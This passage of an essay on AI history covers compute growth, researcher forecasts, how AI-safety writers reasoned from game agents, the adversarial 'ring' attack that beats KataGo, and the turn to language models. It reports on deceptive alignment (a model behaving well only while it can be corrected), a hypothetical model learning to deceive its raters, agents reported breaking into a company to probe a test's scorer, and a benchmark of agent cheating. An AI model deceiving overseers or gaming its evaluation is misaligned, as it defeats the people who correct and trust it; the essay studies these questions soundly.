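and AlexNet won its competition about 61 months before the AlphaGo Zero paper, so each doubling took 61 / 18.2 = 3.35 months. At 3.4 months, compute grows about 11.5-fold a year. If it had doubled every two years, as the number of transistors on a chip roughly does, it would have grown about sixfold over the whole period. The remaining factor of about 50,000 had to come from more specialised chips, more of them, longer runs and much larger budgets. AlexNet had trained on two consumer graphics cards.

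The compute curve depended heavily on its last points, the highest of which was the Go program AlphaGo Zero. It used so much compute because it had to generate its own training data by self-play, with a search at every move. A network trained on a fixed set of labelled images doesn't need that extra computation.

If AlphaGo Zero had needed a tenth of the compute, the rise would have been 30,000-fold, or 14.9 doublings, and the doubling time 4.1 months. With a hundredth, the rise would have been 3,000-fold and the doubling time 5.3 months. This calculation is cruder than refitting the trend to all the systems, but it shows how much one compute-heavy Go program could affect a trend that covered only five years.

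Over the next few years, the compute used by the largest systems grew more slowly than the trend line. The chart put AlphaGo Zero at somewhat under 2,000 petaflop/s-days. Adjusting OpenAI Five's weights had taken 770 by April 2019. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of May 2020, took about 3,640, roughly twice as much as AlphaGo Zero had 31 months earlier. If compute had doubled every 3.4 months, the largest system would by then have used more than 500 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

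Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, has since measured the trend on far more systems. In 2022 its researchers found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. In 2024 Epoch estimated that it was growing by a factor of four to five each year, which means doubling every five to six months. Over five years, compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 200,000-fold, while compute that grows by a factor of 4.5 each year grows about 1,800-fold.

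Amodei and Hernandez were right that training compute was growing much faster than chips were improving, and even Epoch's slower rate means a thousandfold increase in less than five years. But turning the compute curve into a timeline requires an assumption about how much capability the added compute produces. That relation can be loose. In OpenAI's Dota 2 work, Rerun easily beat the earlier OpenAI Five with only about a fifth of the training compute.

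### Games or language models?

The timing of the survey results makes language models a much more likely cause of shorter timelines than games. Zhang and colleagues' review of earlier surveys found that most combined forecasts from before 2016 fell between 2035 and 2050, while most from 2016 onwards fell between 2040 and 2070. Published timelines therefore lengthened in the years when DeepMind and OpenAI were winning at games, though stricter definitions explain at least some of the change.

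Estimates of the risk from human-level AI followed a similar path. The median researcher gave it a 5% chance of an extremely bad result, such as human extinction, in 2016, and 2% in 2019. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median was 5%, and in 2024 it was 10%. Because the question changed, the figures before and after 2020 are not strictly comparable, but nothing in them suggests that AlphaGo Zero or OpenAI Five made the typical machine learning researcher more worried.

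Nobody asked respondents why they chose their dates, and the 2019 dates might have been even later without the game results. The surveys also provide little evidence about the people closest to the milestones. Grace and her colleagues think the 2024 round probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies have been publishing less at the conferences it samples. If a few hundred of these researchers changed their minds, the median would hardly move, even if the change affected what their companies built next.

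## What the game agents taught the AI risk community about agency

The game victories barely changed machine learning researchers' forecasts, but they did change how people who study the risks of advanced AI pictured a dangerous system. Before 2016 they mostly reasoned about an ideal agent that maximises expected utility. Such an agent assigns every outcome a number, its utility, and takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. In the standard example, an AI's utility is the number of paperclips in the world, so it turns everything it can reach into paperclips. The argument did not depend on how the AI was built.

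AlphaGo came close to being an expected utility maximizer. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, a move with a 90% chance of winning has an expected utility of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and AlphaGo searches for the move with the highest expected utility.

### Yudkowsky's time machine

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, used the program to explain what a far more capable opponent would look like. He wrote the post after the second game against Lee Sedol and published it during the third. He suspected that Lee was steadily losing ground in positions that professionals considered even. The professionals judged positions by visible territory, which correlates with winning in human play, while AlphaGo chose moves only to maximise its chance of winning. Yudkowsky concluded that people expect a powerful optimiser to reach its goal by recognisably human means, but the best strategy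 may not use them.

People used to explain the moves of early chess programs psychologically, for instance by saying that a program liked to move its queen. According to Yudkowsky, such explanations don't help predict a modern program's next move, and a human can predict it just as well by imagining a time machine that checks the future and outputs a winning move. He recommended thinking about a paperclip maximiser in the same way, by asking which action leads to the most paperclips.

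Yudkowsky added that people might not recognise a superhuman plan even if they saw all of it. Someone in the 11th century who looked at a diagram of an air conditioner would reject it as a way to cool a house, because they would not know how pressure relates to heat. He did not think AlphaGo was hiding its lead, because it had trained against itself and probably had no model of human players.

After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, Yudkowsky added a note that this "at least partially invalidated" his post. He had advised readers who disagreed with one of AlphaGo's moves to assume the mistake was theirs, and at move 79 that advice would have misled them. He now called the program "superhuman with bugs", and thought the period in which people can still find and exploit a machine's flaws might last longer than he had supposed. He maintained that his argument held for chess, where programs had been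 far stronger than human players for years.

The time machine is a good model of a program only to the extent that the program plays well. It also doesn't explain how a program comes to have a goal, which later writers made their main subject.

### Amplifying a weak overseer

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano (2017), then at OpenAI, described a possible safety method based on AlphaGo Zero. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and nobody knows how to write one that captures everything people care about. AlphaGo Zero improves by using a slow procedure to get better decisions out of a fast network, then training the network to make those decisions directly. Christiano proposed doing the same with a model that starts out weak but has roughly the right intentions.

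| Step | AlphaGo Zero | Christiano's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A network suggests moves and evaluates positions | A answers simple questions |
| Amplify | Tree search uses the network many times to choose a better move | Many calls to A break a hard question into parts and answer each one |
| Train | The network learns to predict the search's choice | A learns to give the amplified answer directly |
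| Repeat | A better network makes the search stronger | A better A makes the amplified system stronger |

Suppose A can answer questions that take a person one minute, and ten such answers can be combined to answer a ten-minute question. After three rounds of this, A could answer 1,000-minute questions, about two days' work. That same month, Yudkowsky described AlphaGo Zero's training as "Paul-Christiano-style capability amplification". *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) developed the idea into a training method for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly.

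The analogy fails in several places. Every simulated game of Go ends with a winner, even if both players move at random, so training eventually checks bad evaluations against a correct result. A reader of Christiano's post pointed out that A gets no such signal, and another participant agreed that AlphaGo Zero was better grounded. If each of ten partial answers is right 99% of the time, all ten are right only about 90% of the time, and there is no final score to reveal the errors.

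Go also cannot show whether amplification preserves good intentions. AlexMennen (2018) observed in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor* that people often measure a Go program on a single scale, without separating its goal from its skill. Christiano himself wrote that tree search in pursuit of a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment with what people want, but he hoped that letting a model think for longer might preserve it.

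In a critique on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky objected that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. If each part carries out a small piece of a calculation without understanding the whole, none can tell whether the result will do good or harm. Another reader worried that a network trained to imitate good answers may not be safe. In a separate 2017 post, Christiano had given his basic strategy a chance of "perhaps as high as 50%" of eventually working for leading reinforcement learning agents.

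### Search outside the network and inside it

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguished what training selects a system for from what the system pursues. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally for actions or plans that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

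Most trained networks are probably like the bottle cap. However, training could produce a network that runs its own search, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer, and the network's objective might differ from the one its trainers chose. In their example, an agent learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors, it might go to the door or to a red object, and its behavior in training is consistent with either.

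A network might need to search to play Go, chess or shogi well, since the best programs for these games combined learned evaluations with a human-written tree search. Hubinger and colleagues thought that if a plain DQN agent, which has no such search, ever played chess well, it would plausibly have learned something like a tree search internally.

They supported this with a simple model. Suppose training supplies P units of optimisation, each of which halves the set of candidate policies, and the environment has N situations that each need a different policy. A network that contributes x units by searching as it plays takes f(x) units to train, so each situation gets

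(P − f(x)) / N + x.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives a crude model of why varied environments could be expected to favour agents that search internally. Suppose training supplies 1,000 units of optimization, divided evenly among the situations an agent faces, and that using 500 of them to build internal search lets the agent add 10 units of its own in every situation. With ten situations, each gets 100 units without internal search and 60 with it. With a thousand situations, each gets 1 unit without it and 10.5 with it. The paper's argument draws on search in these games and not on self-play.

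Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program trained like AlphaZero, has provided a partial test. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) found that its network represents future moves internally and relies on them in some positions. A small model could use the network's internal activity to predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy when there was a single best line. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep, though the look-ahead varied greatly between positions.

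These results show that a network can learn to look ahead. But the prediction was about a plain DQN agent, whereas Leela's network was trained on the results of a tree search, so it had a search to imitate.

Hubinger and colleagues also described a more alarming possibility, deceptive alignment, in which a network behaves well only because it expects training to change it otherwise. Suppose a network with its own target runs five times, and its trainers can change it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to its target on the first run, the trainers correct it and it reaches the target once. If it does what they want on the first two runs and then switches, it reaches the target three times.

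Deceptive alignment requires a goal that lasts across changes to the weights, some understanding of the training process and an expectation that the threat of correction will end. AlphaZero's network takes only the state of a game as input, and nothing suggests that it meets any of these conditions.

### Six parts of agency

Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, thought that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five probably had what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "competence without comprehension", meaning that they did well at the tasks their designers had chosen without understanding what those tasks were. He thought expected utility was little help in predicting what an advanced AI would do, because practically any behaviour maximises some utility function. Instead he listed six abilities that a system can have to different degrees. The last column applies his list to AlphaZero.

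| Ability | Meaning | AlphaZero with its search |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and affects it | None |
| Planning | Considers many sequences of actions, including long ones | Strong within a game |
| Consequentialism | Judges plans by their outcomes | Strong |
| Scale | Takes account of distant and long-term effects | Nothing beyond the end of the game |
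| Coherence | Works as a whole towards the plan it judges best | Fairly strong, though the search can overrule the network |
| Flexibility | Adapts its plans to new circumstances | Searches again at each move, but only in the game it trained on |

Ngo thought these abilities would not come automatically with intelligence, so training would have to select for them. Competition among many agents in a complex world might do that by favouring those that plan further ahead than their rivals. Agents that had competed in a small world might also keep the goal of outcompeting others in a larger one. He admitted that the overall effect was hard to predict, since interaction among humans had also produced altruism.

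The hide-and-seek agents are weak evidence that such a goal would generalise, because even their skills transferred poorly to other tasks. *Multi-agent safety*, an essay on such training regimes, argues more broadly that building a general AI will require a series of training environments, and that machine learning researchers give low priority to designing these environments.

### Does AlphaZero want to win?

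AlphaZero's style of play suggests that it aims to win rather than to maximize territory. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues, 2022) describes how programs of its kind give up points in the endgame when this does not endanger the win, which a program trying to maximize territory would not do.

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce the abilities people associate with intelligence. One of their examples was Go, where researchers had studied openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, and AlphaZero learned them all from a single reward for winning. AlphaZero's success is good evidence about what training can produce, but it does not show that the finished program would seek reward for its own sake.

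Alex Turner, a safety researcher, thought this unlikely for trained agents in general. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If an agent gets a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its ability to recognise and carry rubbish, and there is no particular reason for it to strengthen thoughts about reward. He reserved the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting the reward.

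In 2023 Turner added a note that the essay concerned methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy without a model of the environment. That covers OpenAI Five and the hide-and-seek agents but leaves open whether the essay's argument applies to AlphaZero. One critic argued that AlphaZero does pursue its reward, because with enough simulations its search reaches the end of every line of play and depends only on actual game results. Turner replied that most of AlphaZero's optimisation does not come from searching over actual game results.

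Both are partly right, as a change to the rules would show. Suppose that after training someone altered AlphaZero's copy of the rules of chess so that the player who is checkmated wins. In the opening, few simulations would reach the end of a game, so the search would rely on the network's evaluations and AlphaZero would still try to checkmate its opponent. Near the end, simulations would reach checkmates and score them by the new rule, so AlphaZero would try to get checkmated. Its goal therefore lies partly in the rules its search uses and partly in what the network has learned.

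It is less plausible that the network wants to win when it plays without search. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 chess puzzles in which the middle layers of Leela's network found the winning move but its final output was a different one. The network chose a quiet move in 68.3% of these puzzles, and 45.6% of the puzzles end in checkmate. Yet the network's estimate of who would win favoured the correct move in 97% of cases.

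When the researchers steered the network away from its learned preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. They also report that the tree search would have put almost all its weight on the right move.

AlphaZero with its search pursues winning by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. But people wrote the search and the rules, so AlphaZero is weak evidence about whether a network can acquire a goal of its own through reward.

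The engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether advanced AI needed to be an agent. His report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written for the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, described general AI as a collection of services that each do a particular task, with people involved at many points. AlphaZero fits this description well. It returns a move for each position and does not try to get more games or TPUs.

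Hubinger and colleagues agreed that restricting tasks might make internal optimisers less likely, but warned that a service could still contain an internal optimiser. AlphaZero is also an easy case because the board limits what it can do, whereas an AI that handles email and writes software has no such limit unless someone builds one.

### Simulators and agents

Language models did not fit the picture of an agent that pursues a reward. Developers first train them to predict human-written text. A game agent's moves change the situations it faces next, but a language model's predictions during this training do not affect the text it receives next, so it gets no practice in steering events.

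In 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus called language models simulators. A language model can write a story about two characters with opposite goals without having either goal, just as the laws of physics govern a person's movements without having that person's aims. The prompt largely determines which characters appear. This view distinguished the trained network from the agent, which most earlier arguments about AI risk had treated as the same thing.

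Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that he had thought training with human ratings stopped ChatGPT from being a simulator, but came to see it as a simulator playing a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Bereska and Gavves, of the University of Amsterdam, also described models trained on prediction as simulators, but warned that agents might still emerge by accident or because developers deliberately fine-tune the models with reinforcement learning.

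The researcher Ajeya Cotra had described such an agent in Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures* (2022). Her imaginary model, Alex, is a skilled planner that understands its own situation and learns from rewards given by people. Because people make systematic errors when they judge its work, deceiving them sometimes earns more reward, and she expected training to push Alex towards deception. Alex is close to the reward optimiser that Turner considered unlikely.

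Part of the older picture returned when companies used reinforcement learning to train language models to act, because a model that uses tools affects what it sees next. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a July test seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Cotra's account would explain this as pursuit of the reward itself, and Turner's as a habit that training strengthened because it helped with earlier tasks. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to make a model choose between completing a task and getting credit for it.

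## How superhuman Go programs can still be beaten

In 2022, researchers showed that a Go program far stronger than any professional could lose almost every game to an opponent that most amateurs can beat. AlphaGo had lost its fourth game against Lee Sedol in 2016 after a mistake at move 79, but Go programs had improved greatly since then, and it was reasonable to expect such mistakes to disappear.

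### KataGo and an opponent trained to exploit it

The program was KataGo, which Wu described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). He reported cutting the computation that AlphaZero's method needs by a factor of about 50. KataGo's network learns to predict more than AlphaZero's did, such as who will own each point at the end, so it learns more from each game than it would from the result alone. After 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, it overtook ELF OpenGo, an open-source program in AlphaZero's style that had trained on thousands of GPUs for two weeks. Volunteers have since contributed computing power to train KataGo much further.

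In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network of the time. They estimated that, with 512 simulations per move, it was over 600 Elo points above the world's top player.

The researchers trained an adversarial policy, an opponent designed only to exploit one program's weaknesses. KataGo stayed fixed while the adversary learned, unlike in self-play, where both sides improve. The adversary used tree search, with KataGo's own network supplying KataGo's replies. The adversary's network had about 1 million weights, against 47 million for KataGo's, and started at random. Because an adversary that loses every game learns slowly, the researchers first matched it against an early, weak version of KataGo. They moved to a stronger version each time the adversary won more than half its games, then raised KataGo's search in steps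 to 131,072 simulations per move.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules by taking one corner and scattering stones elsewhere. KataGo, playing without search, passed as if it had won, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them. The computer rules left them on the board, so they cancelled KataGo's territory. KataGo had trained under these rules and the team had configured it to use them, so the exploit was more than a technicality. It stopped working when KataGo used 32 or more simulations per move.

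The team then barred KataGo from passing too early and repeated the training. The second adversary found a much more serious weakness, which also worked on KataGo without the bar on passing:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million simulations, KataGo would need more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer.

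The adversary's 97.3% score against KataGo puts it about 620 Elo points above KataGo. Yet a novice on the team beat the adversary twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS server, where it ranked about 17 kyu, a learner's level. Elo ratings cannot represent this circular pattern, in which KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and beginners beat the adversary.

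### A ring of stones

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces is normally safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

The attack starts with a small group of the attacker's stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it, which is usually good play, and its stones join into a closed ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside, leaving fewer and fewer empty points beside it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it rates the ring as safe and plays elsewhere until the attacker fills the last of these points and captures the whole ring.

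In games it went on to lose, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the opponent captured its stones.

### Human players use the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an American player one level below the top amateur rank, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. He then played without a computer's help against the strongest program available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team, and won 14 games out of 15. The Financial Times spread the news in *Man Beats AI at Go* (February 2023). Mezha.Media quoted Pelrine as saying the method was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

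Pelrine also won after giving the program head starts of three, five and nine stones. Shin Jin-seo, a far stronger player, needed a two-stone head start to win two games out of three against KataGo in 2026. In one game against KataGo, which was using 100,000 simulations per move, Pelrine had the bait in place by move 36 and had surrounded the ring by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another open-source program, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. People using the ring attack have beaten both, as well as Sai and Tencent's FineArt. According to Wang and colleagues, a separate group attacked a replica of AlphaZero and won 65% of games when the replica used 800 simulations per move.

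Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the study, told the Financial Times that people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines". KataGo's results against professionals are still valid, but they measure how well it plays in the kinds of position that strong players usually reach, and the ring attack leads to a different kind.

### Attempts at repair

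Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's training run started 0.08% of its self-play games, about one in 1,250, from positions where a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, which used only 32 simulations per move. The team then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the network at 4,096 simulations per move.

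Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two others. For the second repair, they ran nine rounds in which an attacker learned to beat the defender and the defender then learned to beat that attacker. In each round, 18% of the defender's training games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play.

KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local test of whether a group is safe that fails on large groups. For the third repair, Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, which lets distant parts of the board influence one another directly. The program won two of three games against professionals.

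The table gives the results of new attacks on each repaired program. The last column compares the attacker's total training compute with the defender's.

| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate, by defender's simulations | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
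| Nine rounds | Ring with a small centre | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Ring among many capturable stones | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Transformer | Ring on a crowded board | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

The gift attack is the only one that doesn't involve a ring of stones. KataGo lets its opponent capture two stones as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network's input includes the moves this rule forbids.

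Each repair worked against attacks the program had trained on. After KataGo's developer added positions from the first two attacks in the table, those attacks' win rates fell from 65% to 3% and from 91% to zero. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers to find new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. That defender resisted two separately trained attackers well at 4,096 simulations, but it was about 107 Elo points weaker than the original KataGo.

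The transformer result is good evidence that convolution alone does not cause the weakness. The original adversary, which had not trained against the transformer, still won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 simulations. The compute figure is high because the transformer had trained only briefly, and adapting the attack took less computing than training the transformer. The researchers do not rule out that a much deeper network would do better, but their transformer misjudged a ring even on an 11 by 11 board, where depth should matter less, and it became more vulnerable as it grew stronger. Another group's network, which combined convolution with a transformer, resisted rings better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable.

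Amateurs can defend against all these attacks nearly every time by capturing the stones inside the ring or refusing to give the two stones away.

KataGo is still widely used. *CheatBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents cheat, uses a 2026 version as an opponent. That version's network has the same design as the networks Tseng and colleagues attacked, but *CheatBench* does not test the ring attack. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) used KataGo to measure how tense positions are, and found that the measure changed little between 20 and 200 simulations per move. Such a check would not expose a misjudgement that persists at thousands of simulations.

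Tseng and colleagues did not test the larger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024, and no one seems to have published a new test of the ring attack on KataGo since their study. It is therefore unclear how well KataGo's current networks resist the attack. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a way to find situations in which a program plays badly without training an opponent. If this method worked on a program as strong as KataGo, finding new attacks and training against them could take much less computation.

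### Why self-play and search leave the gap

In theory, idealised self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training corrects mistakes only in the positions its games reach. When KataGo's network wrongly rates a ring of stones as safe, its opponent, a copy of the same network, makes the same mistake and has no reason to attack. The ring survives, and the result of the game seems to confirm the rating.

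Self-play programs add some randomness to their moves, but they are unlikely to find a ring attack by chance because it needs many moves in a row that look wasted. If it needed 20 such moves and the program chose each with a probability of one in ten, only one attempt in 10^20 would complete the sequence. KataGo had played only about 57 million games.

The defender from the nine-round experiment met ring attacks throughout its training and still lost to rings of a slightly different shape, which people find no harder to handle, so lack of experience cannot be the whole explanation. It seems to have learned particular shapes without learning the general idea. Both teams suggest training against a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar's league did, but the nine-round result suggests the population would have to be very varied.

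Search helps because some simulated lines reach the capture, and the network's estimate then falls. Wang and colleagues examined ten positions in which KataGo had made its losing mistake with 1,600 simulations. With 500,000 simulations, it found a winning move in eight of them. But the network also guides the search, so if it rates the ring as safe, few simulations explore the attack. An exhaustive search eight moves deep, at 250 legal moves per turn, would cover about 1.5 × 10^19 sequences.

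The adversary also learned to set deeper traps. An earlier version, playing KataGo at 1,600 simulations, captured the ring an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game. The final version, playing KataGo at 10 million simulations, averaged 8.4 moves. The team then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million simulations and gave it a billion. KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

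### Does the attack need unrealistic access?

The adversary played about a million games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's network on any position. No tournament opponent gets comparable access, and Lee Sedol had only five games against AlphaGo. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these flaws before them. This supports the objection, because even extensive ordinary play did not expose the problem.

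However, only the first attacker needed that access. Pelrine learned the method from game records and beat a program run by a stranger, and others used it on FineArt, whose code is not public. Go players online have since found more kinds of ring, and KataGo's developer added some of them to its training. KataGo's network stays the same until someone retrains it, whereas a person who lost to the same trick twice would probably start to look out for it. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while an attacker is probing it, which would remove part of the attacker's advantage.

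The objection therefore holds for a professional who uses KataGo to study ordinary games, since nobody is trying to steer it into a ring. It is much weaker for any system that strangers can test repeatedly and profit from beating, especially if they can download a similar one.

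## Learning from scratch or from human data: what language models changed

KataGo learned Go without human games, as AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had. In the years after AlphaGo, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI expected agents to acquire general ability the same way, by learning for themselves in simulated worlds, and thought richer worlds would produce more capable agents. In the strongest version of this view, agents would eventually need no human examples. Language models, which learn mainly from human writing, overtook this approach in the early 2020s. Reinforcement learning has since come back as a later stage of training language models.

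### Worlds for agents to learn in

In December 2016, DeepMind and OpenAI each described a platform built on this expectation. In *DeepMind Lab*, Beattie, Leibo and colleagues (2016) argued that general intelligence had only ever arisen in a physically rich world, and that a potentially large part of it could not have arisen otherwise. Robots can learn in the real world, but slowly and at great expense, while a virtual world runs as fast as the computer allows. DeepMind Lab used the engine of Quake III Arena, a 1999 shooting game, and could produce almost 1,000 small images a second on a desktop computer with a graphics card. The agent sees the world in first person and receives the level's score as its reward. In the simplest levels, it collects apples and melons and avoids lemons. Another level generates a new maze for every three-minute game, so the agent has to learn the layout quickly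 and then return to the goal as often as it can.

OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) let agents use existing software. An agent saw the screen and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse, so in principle it could learn any task a person does on a computer. The first release had a thousand environments, including Flash games and browser tasks. OpenAI wanted a single agent that could draw on its experience in these environments to master unfamiliar ones quickly. Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI, wrote in his newsletter that AI's "new strategic battleground" was environments and computation rather than static datasets (Clark (2016), in *Issue 19*).

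OpenAI, however, considered human data useful. Its Universe team recorded people using the software and found that agents had a much better starting point for reinforcement learning if they first imitated the recordings. The best evidence against relying on human data came a year later, when AlphaGo Zero needed less than a day of training to surpass a program trained on human games.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

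Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In his account, building in knowledge helps at first, but progress then levels off until search or learning on a larger scale brings a breakthrough. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

Sutton criticized researchers for programming in their own theories of how thinking works, not for using data made by people. He counted speech recognition as a success for learning from huge training sets, which consist of recorded speech. A language model that learns from text with a general-purpose network follows his advice. But he also wanted agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and a language model contains a great deal that people have discovered.

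Sutton wrote that earlier attempts to use human knowledge in Go had "proved irrelevant, or worse". That is too harsh for AlphaGo, which relied on hand-designed inputs and a network trained to imitate human players. AlphaGo Zero succeeded without either, which fits his claim about the long run.

### Why the route stalled

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, wrote that game-playing agents "did not leap the gap" from simulations with one precise reward to open-ended problems. Universe had this problem from the start. OpenAI looked through more than 30,000 Flash games and released 1,000, but only 100 of those came with a reward function. Each game stored its score differently, so the team trained a separate network to read scores off the screen. An ordinary website has no score to read, so someone must write a program that recognises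 success at each task.

Even when a task has a reward, an agent that learns from scratch may never find it. Universe's screen had 1,024 by 768 pixels, so a button of 100 by 30 pixels covers about 1/262 of it. If a task requires clicking four such buttons in a row, random clicking succeeds about once in 4.7 billion attempts, or once in 600 years at one click per second. OpenAI reported that exploration was difficult in some browser tasks, but that agents could solve them by imitating recordings of humans. AlphaStar's team also used human games after finding that self-play alone was unlikely to discover StarCraft II strategies.

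Skills also transferred poorly to new tasks. OpenAI identified this problem in 2016, but three years later its hide-and-seek agents still gained little from their training when they faced new tasks in the same simulator. DeepMind's XLand agents transferred better, but only within one kind of simulated world. Every simulator also has its own limits. *Unity* (2018), a paper about a competing platform, points out that DeepMind Lab could show only first-person views and relied on decades-old software for its graphics and physics.

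### Why text gave breadth

Pretraining a language model needs neither a simulator nor a score. The network reads a passage and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The passage itself contains the right answer, and training reduces

loss = −ln(probability the network gave to the actual next token).

If the network gave the right token a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3. At 0.6 it is 0.5.

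This single objective rewards many skills, because people have written about nearly everything they do. Being able to add helps a model predict the last line of a worked sum, and knowing what a program is for helps it predict the next line of code. Silver and Sutton attribute the breadth of language models to the huge diversity of tasks in human text. The tasks also share one format, so a single network can learn them all, whereas DQN needed a separate network for each of 49 Atari games. A trained model can often do a new task from instructions or a few examples in its input, without changing its weights.

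Pretraining uses data no more efficiently than the game agents did. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, according to figures the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cited in a 2025 interview. A person reading five tokens a second without sleeping would need about 95,000 years to read that much, roughly twice the 45,000 years of Dota 2 that OpenAI Five played. Patel estimated that the 70-billion-weight version stores only about 0.07 bits per token it was trained on. It therefore cannot have memorised most of the text, which probably favours learning patterns that recur across many documents.

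DeepMind later used its simulated worlds to produce training data for Gato, a 2022 system that used one network for many kinds of task. The team trained a reinforcement learning agent in DeepMind Lab and recorded its play. *A Generalist Agent* (2022) reports that Gato's training data included recordings from 254 levels.

### Was the Atari period a misstep?

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who worked on Universe's browser tasks, told Dwarkesh Patel in *AGI is still a decade away* that the years in which "everyone was doing reinforcement learning on games" were a misstep. He had doubted that games would lead to general AI and wanted to build an agent that could do office work, but he said his own project was also "way too early". Its rewards were too sparse, and its networks lacked the understanding of text and images that today's computer-using agents get by starting from a language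 model.

Patel put the opposing case on Sutton's behalf, arguing that animals make sense of the world without language or labelled examples, so it is reasonable to want an AI that does the same. Three gigabytes of DNA cannot specify every connection in a human brain, so on this view evolution supplies a way of learning rather than the knowledge that pretraining supplies.

Karpathy replied that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, too soon to have learned to run by trial and error. He accepted that evolution must compress a great deal, but nobody knows how to repeat it, and he called pretraining a "crappy evolution" that people can run. He also conceded that language models may rely too much on what they know, and he would like to remove some of that knowledge while keeping the ability to solve problems.

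Universe's results support Karpathy about the order of work, since imitation succeeded in 2016 where exploration from scratch had trouble. "Misstep" is harder to justify for the methods, because PPO came out of the games period and remained in use afterward, although researchers might have invented it without the games.

Silver and Sutton defend the earlier research on games because AlphaZero could discover strategies no one had taught it. They argue that the field lost this ability when it turned to human data, since training a model only to imitate people does little to push it beyond what people already do.

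### Reinforcement learning on top of a language model

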